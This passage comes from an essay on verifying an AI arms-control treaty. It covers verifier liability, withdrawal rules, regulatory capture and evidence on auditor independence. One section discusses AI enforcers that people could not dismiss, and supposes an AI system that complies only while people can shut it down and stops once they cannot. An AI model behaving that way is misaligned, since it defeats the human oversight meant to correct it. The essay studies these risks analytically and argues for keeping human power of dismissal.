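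The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for AI, since its inspectors also see military and commercial secrets. Its confidentiality annex exempts the organisation from liability when its staff leak information. The director-general can discipline the staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. A special commission considers disputes over confidentiality between a member state and the organisation. These rules put pressure on individuals, who are easier to deter with penalties than an institution without owners. But the rules cover only leaks, so they offer no remedy to a state harmed by a false clean report.

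An AI treaty could create its own tribunal to hold its institution liable without involving national courts. Given what happened in Haiti, the states joining the treaty should insist on appointing the judges and paying into a compensation fund before inspections begin. Some of the residual trust would then move to the tribunal, because the states would be relying on its judges to be honest.

### Leaving and complaining

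A government that can't sue a verifier may still be able to leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation ("exit") with staying and complaining ("voice"). Exit put Andersen out of business, but it often works less well. Hirschman also thought exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first.

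One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which ran badly despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers switched to lorries, and the railways could carry on without them because public money covered the losses. Hirschman also suggested, in a remark quoted by the Washington Monthly, that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want their most troublesome critics to have somewhere else to go.

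An AI treaty could suffer from the same problem. Suppose ten states belong to it, and only two have experts who can notice that the evaluators keep neglecting the eighth disguise. If those two leave, the other eight will keep receiving clean reports, and nobody who understands the fault will be left to complain. If they stay, they have a better chance of getting the tests changed, especially since the institution knows they could leave. Threatening to leave may therefore do more good than leaving. Ordinary citizens can't make that threat, because only their governments can leave.

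### States that left

Arms treaties usually allow members to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have endangered the country's supreme interests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required six months' notice. Under both, the state decides for itself whether events are serious enough to justify leaving.

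North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. By early 1993 inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent, and they asked to see two more sites. That March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, just after sending the inspectors home, it announced that it would leave almost immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the other members have never settled whether it legally left.

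The inspectors had asked good questions in 1993, so this was a case of a state leaving because verification worked. If a state left an AI treaty, outsiders would have to consider whether it did so for the same reason or because the verifier was corrupt.

The United States left the INF Treaty for the opposite reason. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspectors could settle the dispute. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Leaving was a poor punishment for cheating because it also freed Russia from the treaty's limits.

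New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in stages. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from the week it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

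No new limits have followed. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for rejecting Russia's offer to keep the main limits while the two sides worked on a successor, and notes that negotiations have not begun. Trump met the Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. But Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable.

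### Somewhere else to go

People who leave a verifier usually need another one. After Andersen's collapse, four very large accounting firms remained: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Suppose a multinational wants to replace one of them as its auditor. Another may sell it consulting services that bar the firm from auditing it, and a third may already work for its main competitor. That leaves one firm, which will know it has no rival for the job.

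Having so few firms weakens liability too. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors made it pay $456 million but deferred prosecution, and many observers thought they did so partly to avoid reducing the four firms to three. If a treaty had only one competent team of evaluators, governments would find it similarly hard to dismiss that team, whatever it had done. They could prepare for this by giving a standby team a fifth of the inspections every year. That would cost more, but the standby team would stay in practice and provide a second opinion.

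### Binding states without trapping them

Leaving an enforcer must be hard enough that it can bind states, but easy enough that it has reason to fear losing them. Suppose a forbidden training run would be worth $50 billion to a state, and staying under a captured institution would cost the state $30 billion because its rival could cheat unnoticed. If leaving costs $20 billion, the state can escape the captured institution, but it can also leave to do the forbidden run. If leaving costs $60 billion, the state will keep its promise, but it will also put up with the captured institution. No single exit cost works here, because it would have to be above $50 billion and below $30 billion.

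The treaty could reduce the penalty for leaving with good reason, but whoever judged the reason would become the final verifier. It seems better to let a state dismiss its inspectors while remaining bound by the cap on computation. Russia's suspension of New START did this badly because it left the limits in place with no inspections. A better rule would keep the old inspectors working until the standby team took over.

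Long notice periods are another compromise. Suppose a forbidden run takes four months. A state that gives three months' notice and starts the run the same day will finish it a month after the treaty stops applying, so its rival gets little time to respond. If the notice period is a year, the state must either wait or do the run while inspectors are still there. But a year is a long time to stay under inspectors who are corrupt, and the way North Korea counted its notice period suggests that some states won't wait. States could therefore post a bond when they join and lose it if they stop inspections early.

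A sunset clause ends a treaty on a fixed date unless its members renew it. This gives the verifier a regular reason to perform well, but each renewal also puts the treaty's limits at risk. If two governments must both agree to renew, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing each time, the treaty has a 64% chance of surviving one renewal and a 26% chance of surviving three. If the treaty instead continues unless both governments vote to end it, its chance of surviving three votes is 88%.

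Review dates let members criticise a treaty without ending it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a review conference every five years. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, they had to decide whether to extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely, and they chose indefinitely. This made the treaty more secure, but states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

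A treaty could instead put the sunset clause on the verifier's mandate and leave the limits permanent, but a state that is cheating could then refuse to renew a good verifier. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council renewed each year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, after the panel had investigated reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Eleven other states set up their own monitoring team, but Russia rejects it. To prevent this, an AI treaty could keep the existing verifier in office until the members agreed on another, or appoint the next one from a list they had agreed in advance. The list seems safer, because under the first option a state that benefits from a captured verifier could keep it in office by never agreeing to a replacement.

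### A machine that nobody can leave

AI could make some agreements far harder to escape. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how rivals who don't trust each other's promises could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The rivals could jointly design AGI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. This would address a commonly cited cause of war, which is that states often can't commit themselves to a bargain both would prefer to fighting.

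Human institutions drift from their original purposes, partly because their leaders die and their successors want different things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways an AI institution could avoid this. It could use digital error correction to preserve a record of its goals almost perfectly. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI system, which would have had no time to drift. It could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different experiences, to cancel out random changes.

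They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution, it could last for millions of years. They are less sure that engineers could give AI systems the intended goals, and make sure the systems kept them, than that the goals could be stored and defended. They claim that this is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

Liability would do little to deter an enforcer like this. A fine won't deter an AI system whose goals don't depend on money, and if its goals are the right ones, there is nothing to deter. Governments would have to get the goals right before handing over power. This is the same problem as certifying the AI verifier, but with far more at stake. Fresh copies and votes wouldn't correct a mistake in the original design, because every copy would contain it.

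The right to leave looks more promising. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make an institution resist all changes except those that people endorse, for example by voting. Two governments could design their enforcer so that they could amend it or switch it off only together. Each would then stay bound when tempted to break the agreement, and they could still correct a mistake that harmed them both. But if the mistake favoured one government, that government could block the correction.

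Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution could become stable gradually, first for decades and later for centuries, as its designers gained experience. A treaty could start with a one-year mandate and lengthen it after each good review. However, good behaviour under a short mandate is weak evidence of good behaviour under a permanent one. Once nobody can take the mandate away, *V* in the condition for honesty falls to zero. A human institution that had stayed honest only to win renewal would lose that reason, and an AI system that had learned to comply only while people could shut it down might stop complying then. Governments would be wise to keep the power of dismissal until they can dependably check an AI system's goals, which they can't do now.

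## The case against trusting any final verifier

The power to dismiss a verifier is useful only if governments can tell when to use it. Some critics of auditing and regulation doubt they can, because a useless or captured verifier may look just like a good one from outside. Another worry is that a powerful enough institution could stop anyone from acting on the problems they noticed.

### Comfort without knowledge

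Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that an audit can reassure people even when they learn very little from it. A large organisation does far too much for outsiders to examine, so auditors mostly examine its controls, meaning its procedures, internal reviews and records of both. This gives the organisation a reason to produce whatever auditors can examine.

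British universities were one of Power's examples. Reviewers of teaching could not sit through every lecture, so they checked whether a university had procedures for approving courses and collecting students' opinions, and paperwork to prove that staff followed them. A department could satisfy the reviewers by writing better documents while its lectures stayed the same.

In some organisations, a few administrators deal with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff start to prefer work that leaves a good record, which is close to O'Neill's complaint about targets. Power thought that scandals rarely discredit auditing itself, because people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answered critics who asked what keeps this going by pointing to his model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the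 audit society* (2021), in which keeping an audit trail trains people to keep producing auditable records.

The treaty's evaluators could easily make this mistake. Suppose the AI verifier raises 400 alerts a year at one data centre, and staff must investigate each alert within a day and record why they closed it. The evaluators read all 400 records, find them complete and punctual, and certify the site. But if the staff wrongly closed 40 of them, the records for those 40 alerts will look like all the others.

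This is a good argument against auditing the records, but not against auditing in general. If the evaluators choose 20 closed alerts at random and investigate the jobs behind them, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 40. Power would probably approve, since he wrote in The Independent in 1994 that fraud and waste tend to flourish without strict outside oversight, and that society therefore needs audits, often very demanding ones. He objected to a narrow kind of audit that was displacing other kinds of accountability. He also treated financial, medical and quality audits as versions of one idea, so his argument doesn't show that they all fail equally. It is strongest where nobody can check the work directly, and a well-disguised training run may still look harmless when an evaluator reopens the file.

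### Capture without bribes

Evaluators who examine the right things may still favour the people they examine. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 per person, too little to make most people study oil policy, while the oil companies stood to gain billions. He also cited truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s. Trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

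AI inspections would create a similar imbalance. A company that could lose a $1 billion training run would study the evaluators' rules closely, while few citizens would read them. Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to regulators, and that reformers would have to change the regulators' political support and stop rewarding them for serving the industry.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) describes influences on regulators that don't require anyone to be selfish. For example, a regulator may depend on the industry for information that it is unable to review sceptically. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital. In return, the commission gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it hardly used them. An AI company could offer evaluators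 a similar bargain by giving generous access to those who accept the company's own measurements.

Careers can have the same effect. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in decisions that suited the industry, and just over a year later took a senior job at a company the commission regulated. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible here but not proven. Few people can evaluate advanced AI, and the companies under inspection employ many of them. An evaluator who might want to work at one of these companies has a reason to be lenient with it long before receiving a job offer.

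Shared beliefs are harder to guard against. ProMarket's account of Kwak's work lists three ways in which regulators come to agree with an industry: they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, proposed exempting them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it. Kwak suggests that financial regulators in those years sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. Evaluators who sincerely held such beliefs would have no payments to disclose, and the threat of a fine would do little to deter them, because they would think their reports were correct.

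### Proving capture and measuring it

It is much easier to suspect capture than to prove it. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss think that someone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
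2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

Many famous allegations fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what Olney predicted. Another supposed example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, report that research by Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture. Every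 major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

Stigler's evidence also did not fully support his thesis. He tried to use an occupation's size and how urban it was to predict when states would license it, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A ProMarket reassessment 50 years later cited his claim that industries acquire regulation as the main example of his overclaiming.

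Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss some real capture. Their requirement to show intent makes sense for a scholar accusing an industry, but a government deciding whether to believe a clean report doesn't need to prove anyone's motives. An evaluator who picked up the host's assumptions by accident will miss the same violations as one the host deliberately cultivated. Measuring performance would be more useful for a treaty. The rival government could plant violations at randomly chosen sites and compare the share that long-serving teams report with the share that newcomers report. If the figures were 60% and 90%, the difference would roughly measure how much familiarity reduces detection, whatever the mechanism. Field experiments have used a broadly similar method to measure the effects of auditors' dependence on the companies they audit.

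Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it *weak* if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and *strong* if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

The figures used earlier suggest when relying on a treaty's verifier might do more harm than good. With a 20% chance of capture, the institution misses 28% of violations. Suppose a government's own intelligence agencies would miss 50%. If the government trusts the institution enough to stop spying, it gains only while the chance of capture is below about 44%. Above that, the institution misses more violations than the agencies would. If the government keeps spying, and the two sources fail independently, even an institution with a 60% chance of capture reduces the share missed from 50% to 32%. A bad verifier therefore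 does most of its harm when people trust it enough to give up their other checks.

Some agencies resist capture better than others. Moss and Carpenter describe Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that three American public health agencies, which had built up their own scientific expertise, were much more independent of industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. Moss and Carpenter also qualify Laffont and Martimort's case for dividing a regulator's work. Work by Nolan McCarty suggests that in very complex industries the problem may be a shortage of expertise, and dividing that expertise could make each regulator more dependent on insiders. If only 30 people outside the companies can test an AI verifier properly, three rival teams of ten may each have to ask the companies' engineers for help.

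### Who enforces the conditions?

The remaining argument concerns power, and it would apply even to a verifier that started out honest and competent. Somebody has to make the institution publish its evidence, admit its auditors, pay its fines and let dissatisfied members leave, and somebody has to protect its rivals. National governments and courts can usually do this, but an institution strong enough to hold great powers to a treaty might be stronger than any of them. Stigler observed that the power to coerce is the one resource a state doesn't share with even its mightiest citizens. An institution with that power could declare its evidence secret, turn auditors away, refuse to pay fines and forbid withdrawal. The five conditions would then protect people only for as long as the institution allowed, so anyone relying on them would be relying on its good behaviour, and the regress of guardians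 would return.

Much weaker bodies have undone checks like these, as Russia did when it vetoed the UN panel on North Korea. Kwak's chapter opens with a subtler case, in which a regulator weakened a lawsuit against a bank without taking away the right to sue. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992, alleging that its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the Comptroller's office, which supervised Citibank, proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest. Under that rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the rule, but deferred to the regulator.

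One answer is that nobody needs to stand above the institution if it can't function without others who are free to refuse. Imagine that it depends on five bodies: two governments that fund it, a court that validates its orders, a company that runs its computers and a third state that supplies its guards. It must stop work if any three of them refuse to cooperate. If each has a 70% chance of refusing when the institution abuses its power, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three refuse is about 84%. But if the institution can first disable two of the five, for instance by replacing the judges and taking over the computers, stopping it requires all three of the others to refuse, and the chance of that is only about 34%.

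The answer therefore requires that none of the bodies can disable the others before they act. Each must also be able to discover an abuse and refuse to cooperate without the institution's permission. And each must expect others to refuse too, since a body that resists alone will probably suffer for nothing. A treaty can help by defining abuses that everyone will recognise at once, such as a missed publication date or an auditor refused entry. A vague duty to act "responsibly" would leave each body unsure whether the others saw a breach.

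All this is weakest against a verifier with overwhelming force. Human rulers need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who sometimes disobey. The AI enforcer that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have its own military power and might need hardly any human cooperation. If it could carry on without the five bodies, they could not stop it even if all five refused to cooperate. The enforcer's earlier promises would not change that, so the protection has to come from never letting one body both carry out inspections and control the force. An institution that can only report violations is much safer to trust, but states then have to punish violations themselves, and they may not.

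### The cost of refusing

Sceptics can accept some verification and still limit how much they risk on it. They might let the institution certify the AI verifier but not operate the chips or decide on punishments. They might also insist on steps they can reverse, perhaps starting with inspections at five data centres for one year while keeping their intelligence agencies at full strength. But if a state has 100 data centres, inspecting five leaves 95 in which to hide a forbidden run, and a state that cheats can also easily reverse these steps.

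Others would have no such institution at all. Many of Stigler's followers similarly recommended abolishing regulation. Moss and Carpenter think abolition is justified only when capture is strong, and that even then a replacement may be better. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling and replaced it, rather than leave the oil companies to inspect themselves. The case for refusing to create an institution is much stronger when it would command irresistible force, because a mistake might then be permanent.

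A government that declines to trust the verifier has to rely on its own spies and its rival's word. If 10% of states cheat and the spies catch half of them, about 5.3% of the states that appear to comply are cheating, compared with 3.0% after a clean report from the fallible institution. Without inspections, more states may cheat. If 25% do, about 14% of the states that appear to comply are cheating, and a government facing those odds may decide to rush ahead with its own forbidden training run.

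Citizens are in a worse position, since they have no spies and would have to believe whatever their own government said about its rival. They have a similar problem with AI companies. Outside evaluators such as METR face serious criticisms, but people who dismiss their reports are left mostly with what the companies say about themselves.

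## Can auditors be independent of those they audit?

How much an outside evaluator's report adds to a company's own statements depends on how independent the evaluator is. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and their colleagues argued in articles in 1997 and 2002 that an auditor who is deeply involved in a client's interests finds it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, fines and bonuses may achieve little, because biased auditors will believe their own reports. Many economists think instead that auditors mostly report what is in their financial interest, so changing who hires, pays and checks them should change what they write. The best evidence comes from outside AI, and the best single study is about factory smoke and waste water.

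### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules included some safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

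Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- *Selection*: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
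- *Payment*: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- *Rechecks*: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- *Pay for accuracy*: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors, judged by the rechecks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

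Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
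|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%. Roughly a third of the readings reported to the regulator as within the limit under the old system were false, since auditors put about 85% of readings within the limit and rechecks found only 56% there. For the reformed system, the estimate is about 8%.

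Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the reformed system, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the false reports came largely from the arrangement rather than from a few dishonest firms. But the reform also cut the tie between auditor and client, so it doesn't show that bonuses could overcome the long, friendly relationships that worry Bazerman.

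### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got them all at once. They think each change depended on the others. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and do no better work. And if auditors weren't randomly assigned, plants would choose lenient ones, so auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

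Two findings, neither from a randomised comparison, hint at the separate effects of pay for accuracy and surprise rechecks. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings vary), after falling throughout the previous year. Auditors working under the old system also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise recheck.

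Gujarat already required auditors to have professional qualifications, limited how long they could stay with a plant and set a severe penalty for lying, but auditors still filed false reports. The penalty was a weak deterrent while nobody was repeating the measurements.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in less than 10% of cases where plants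 were slightly over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where they were more than ten times over.

In a companion experiment published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the regulator's own inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. So random selection is a good way to check auditors, but inspectors looking for violations also need freedom to follow their suspicions.

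The main trial lasted only two years, and in a typical year about 30% of plants under each system filed no audit. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Expert audits and village meetings

Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator. People who favour open evidence might think it better to let the public do the checking. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) tested government audits and public participation in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800.

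Olken told randomly chosen villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Separately, he picked villages at random to receive 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where local officials accounted for the money. Some of these villages also got anonymous comment forms, and someone read out a summary of the replies at each meeting. To measure theft, Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent with an estimate of what its road had cost to build. For that estimate, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages.

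The certainty of an audit reduced missing money from 27.7% of spending to 19.2%. Inviting villagers to the meetings raised attendance by about 40%, but neither invitations nor comment forms had a clear effect on the total missing, with estimates from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages. Villagers who had worked on the road could hope to recover that money, whereas everyone shared the benefit of stopping the theft of gravel. Olken found signs that villagers knew more about missing materials than about missing wages, so they probably lacked motive, not information. Comment forms reduced theft when schools handed them out but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

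This is a warning against publishing an AI verifier's test results and leaving the public to judge them. Citizens have less reason to study chip records than villagers had to ask about gravel. But Olken's trial did not test Cotra's proposal to publish expert evidence for other scientists to examine. A rival government's scientists are more like the road workers, since they have a personal stake in finding what is missing.

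Publicity also contributed to the audits' effect. Villages expected the auditors to read out their findings at a public meeting, and the threat worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages.

The audits had weaknesses that Power would recognise. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they examined, but most of the faults were in paperwork, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. The paperwork was still informative, because villages with better records had less money missing. Audits may also have pushed some corruption into areas the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. A state facing a strict audit of its chip records might similarly move a forbidden run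 to chips that keep no records.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and were more optimistic about participation. In villages with no special audit, invitations and comment forms distributed through schools were associated with a fall in missing money from 30.3% to 21.2%, nearly as large as the fall to 19.2% from an audit alone. In villages that expected an audit, the invitations and forms made almost no difference. People there were less likely to attend the meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with everything. This is only suggestive, because Gonzalez and colleagues split a fairly small sample after the results were known, but it lends some support to the earlier worry that governments will relax their own checks once they have an institution to rely on.

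A later experiment supports checks from outside. Kahsay and Bulte (2021), in *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management*, varied who monitored Ethiopian forest user groups. Monitoring and punishment from above raised members' incomes and reduced inequality, while monitoring by the members themselves had no effect on their livelihoods.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

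The Indonesian auditors worked for the central government, so the villages neither chose nor paid them. But auditors who are independent in that sense may still be lenient, as the supervision of American banks shows. Many banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners, who visit every 12 or 18 months and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5. The rotation is fixed in advance, so neither group should find the banks in worse condition on average.

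*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners partly offset them by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of banks' management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

This study has no independent check, like Gujarat's rechecks or Olken's holes in the road, to show which examiners were right. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state regulators, made this objection to an earlier version. CSBS (2012) argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one and pointed out that state examiners understand local conditions. It added that state and federal examiners work together too closely for researchers to treat their examinations as independent.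 In partial answer, Agarwal and colleagues found that states with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state examiners had been more lenient than its federal ones. But weak local economies might have contributed to both the leniency and the failures. The 2013 version states that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, while the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that it may.

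Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, made supervisors lenient. State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they were short of money and skilled staff. A supervisor may be independent of a bank but not of the people who would suffer if it closed. Evaluators from a country that depends heavily on its AI industry could be lenient for the same reason, even if they accept no favours.

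The study also suggests that taking turns is a poor way to use two supervisors. Before the rotation began, both examined each bank in every cycle, and supervision was stricter. Under a treaty, two evaluation teams should therefore examine the same data centre in the same period and report separately, so that a lenient team can't undo a strict team's work a year later.

### Examiners who work inside banks

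The closest precedent for evaluators based inside an AI company is the examiners who work year-round on the premises of the largest banks. Resident examiners see more than visitors do, but they also spend their days with the people they supervise. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. Beim's report described a culture in which staff deferred to banks, looked for consensus and were afraid to speak up. One employee told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

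Beim relied on interviews and had no comparison group. A later, disputed case fits the report. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra to help examine Goldman Sachs. Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. She alleged that managers pressed her to change a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

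Moving examiners around more often might keep them from growing too close to a bank, but it also means that teams lose knowledge of the bank. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by one of its offices, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in that office in 2008 and planned to examine it, but never did. The team had since lost much of its knowledge of the office through staff turnover.

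Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that got different amounts of attention from supervisors because of their size rank within their Federal Reserve district. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans but didn't grow more slowly. It therefore seems worth keeping examiners close to the work while protecting those who disagree with their managers. Many of Beim's criticisms were about how the New York Fed treated its own staff. An AI evaluator with an unwelcome finding should be able to put it on record without a manager's permission.

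### Rating agencies and the people who pay them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging borrowers, as Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P raised its ratings only where it had most to gain from pleasing the borrower, for instance where the expected fees were high.

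Competition may make this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a third large rating agency alongside S&P and Moody's. Where Fitch had a bigger share of an industry's ratings, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting defaults. A likely explanation is that an agency has more reason to please its clients when they can easily switch to another. But Fitch didn't gain its share at random, and Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found that the link with higher ratings disappeared once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore much weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

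Competition seems to help more when the competitors have different customers. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to cover the same companies. This fits the theory that rival inspectors need opposed interests. Three AI evaluation firms that compete for contracts from the same few companies would be more like S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which all depend on borrowers for revenue.

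### Inspecting the audit firms

Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress left that arrangement in place but changed who checks the auditors. Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

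Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, so researchers can compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied the gradual introduction of PCAOB inspections in the United States and found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings reports once the inspections applied, presumably because they believed the reports more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that over 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they were of lower quality than the firms that stayed.

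None of these studies was randomised, and the act changed many other rules at the same time. Still, the studies suggest that inspection can improve audits even if clients keep paying for them.

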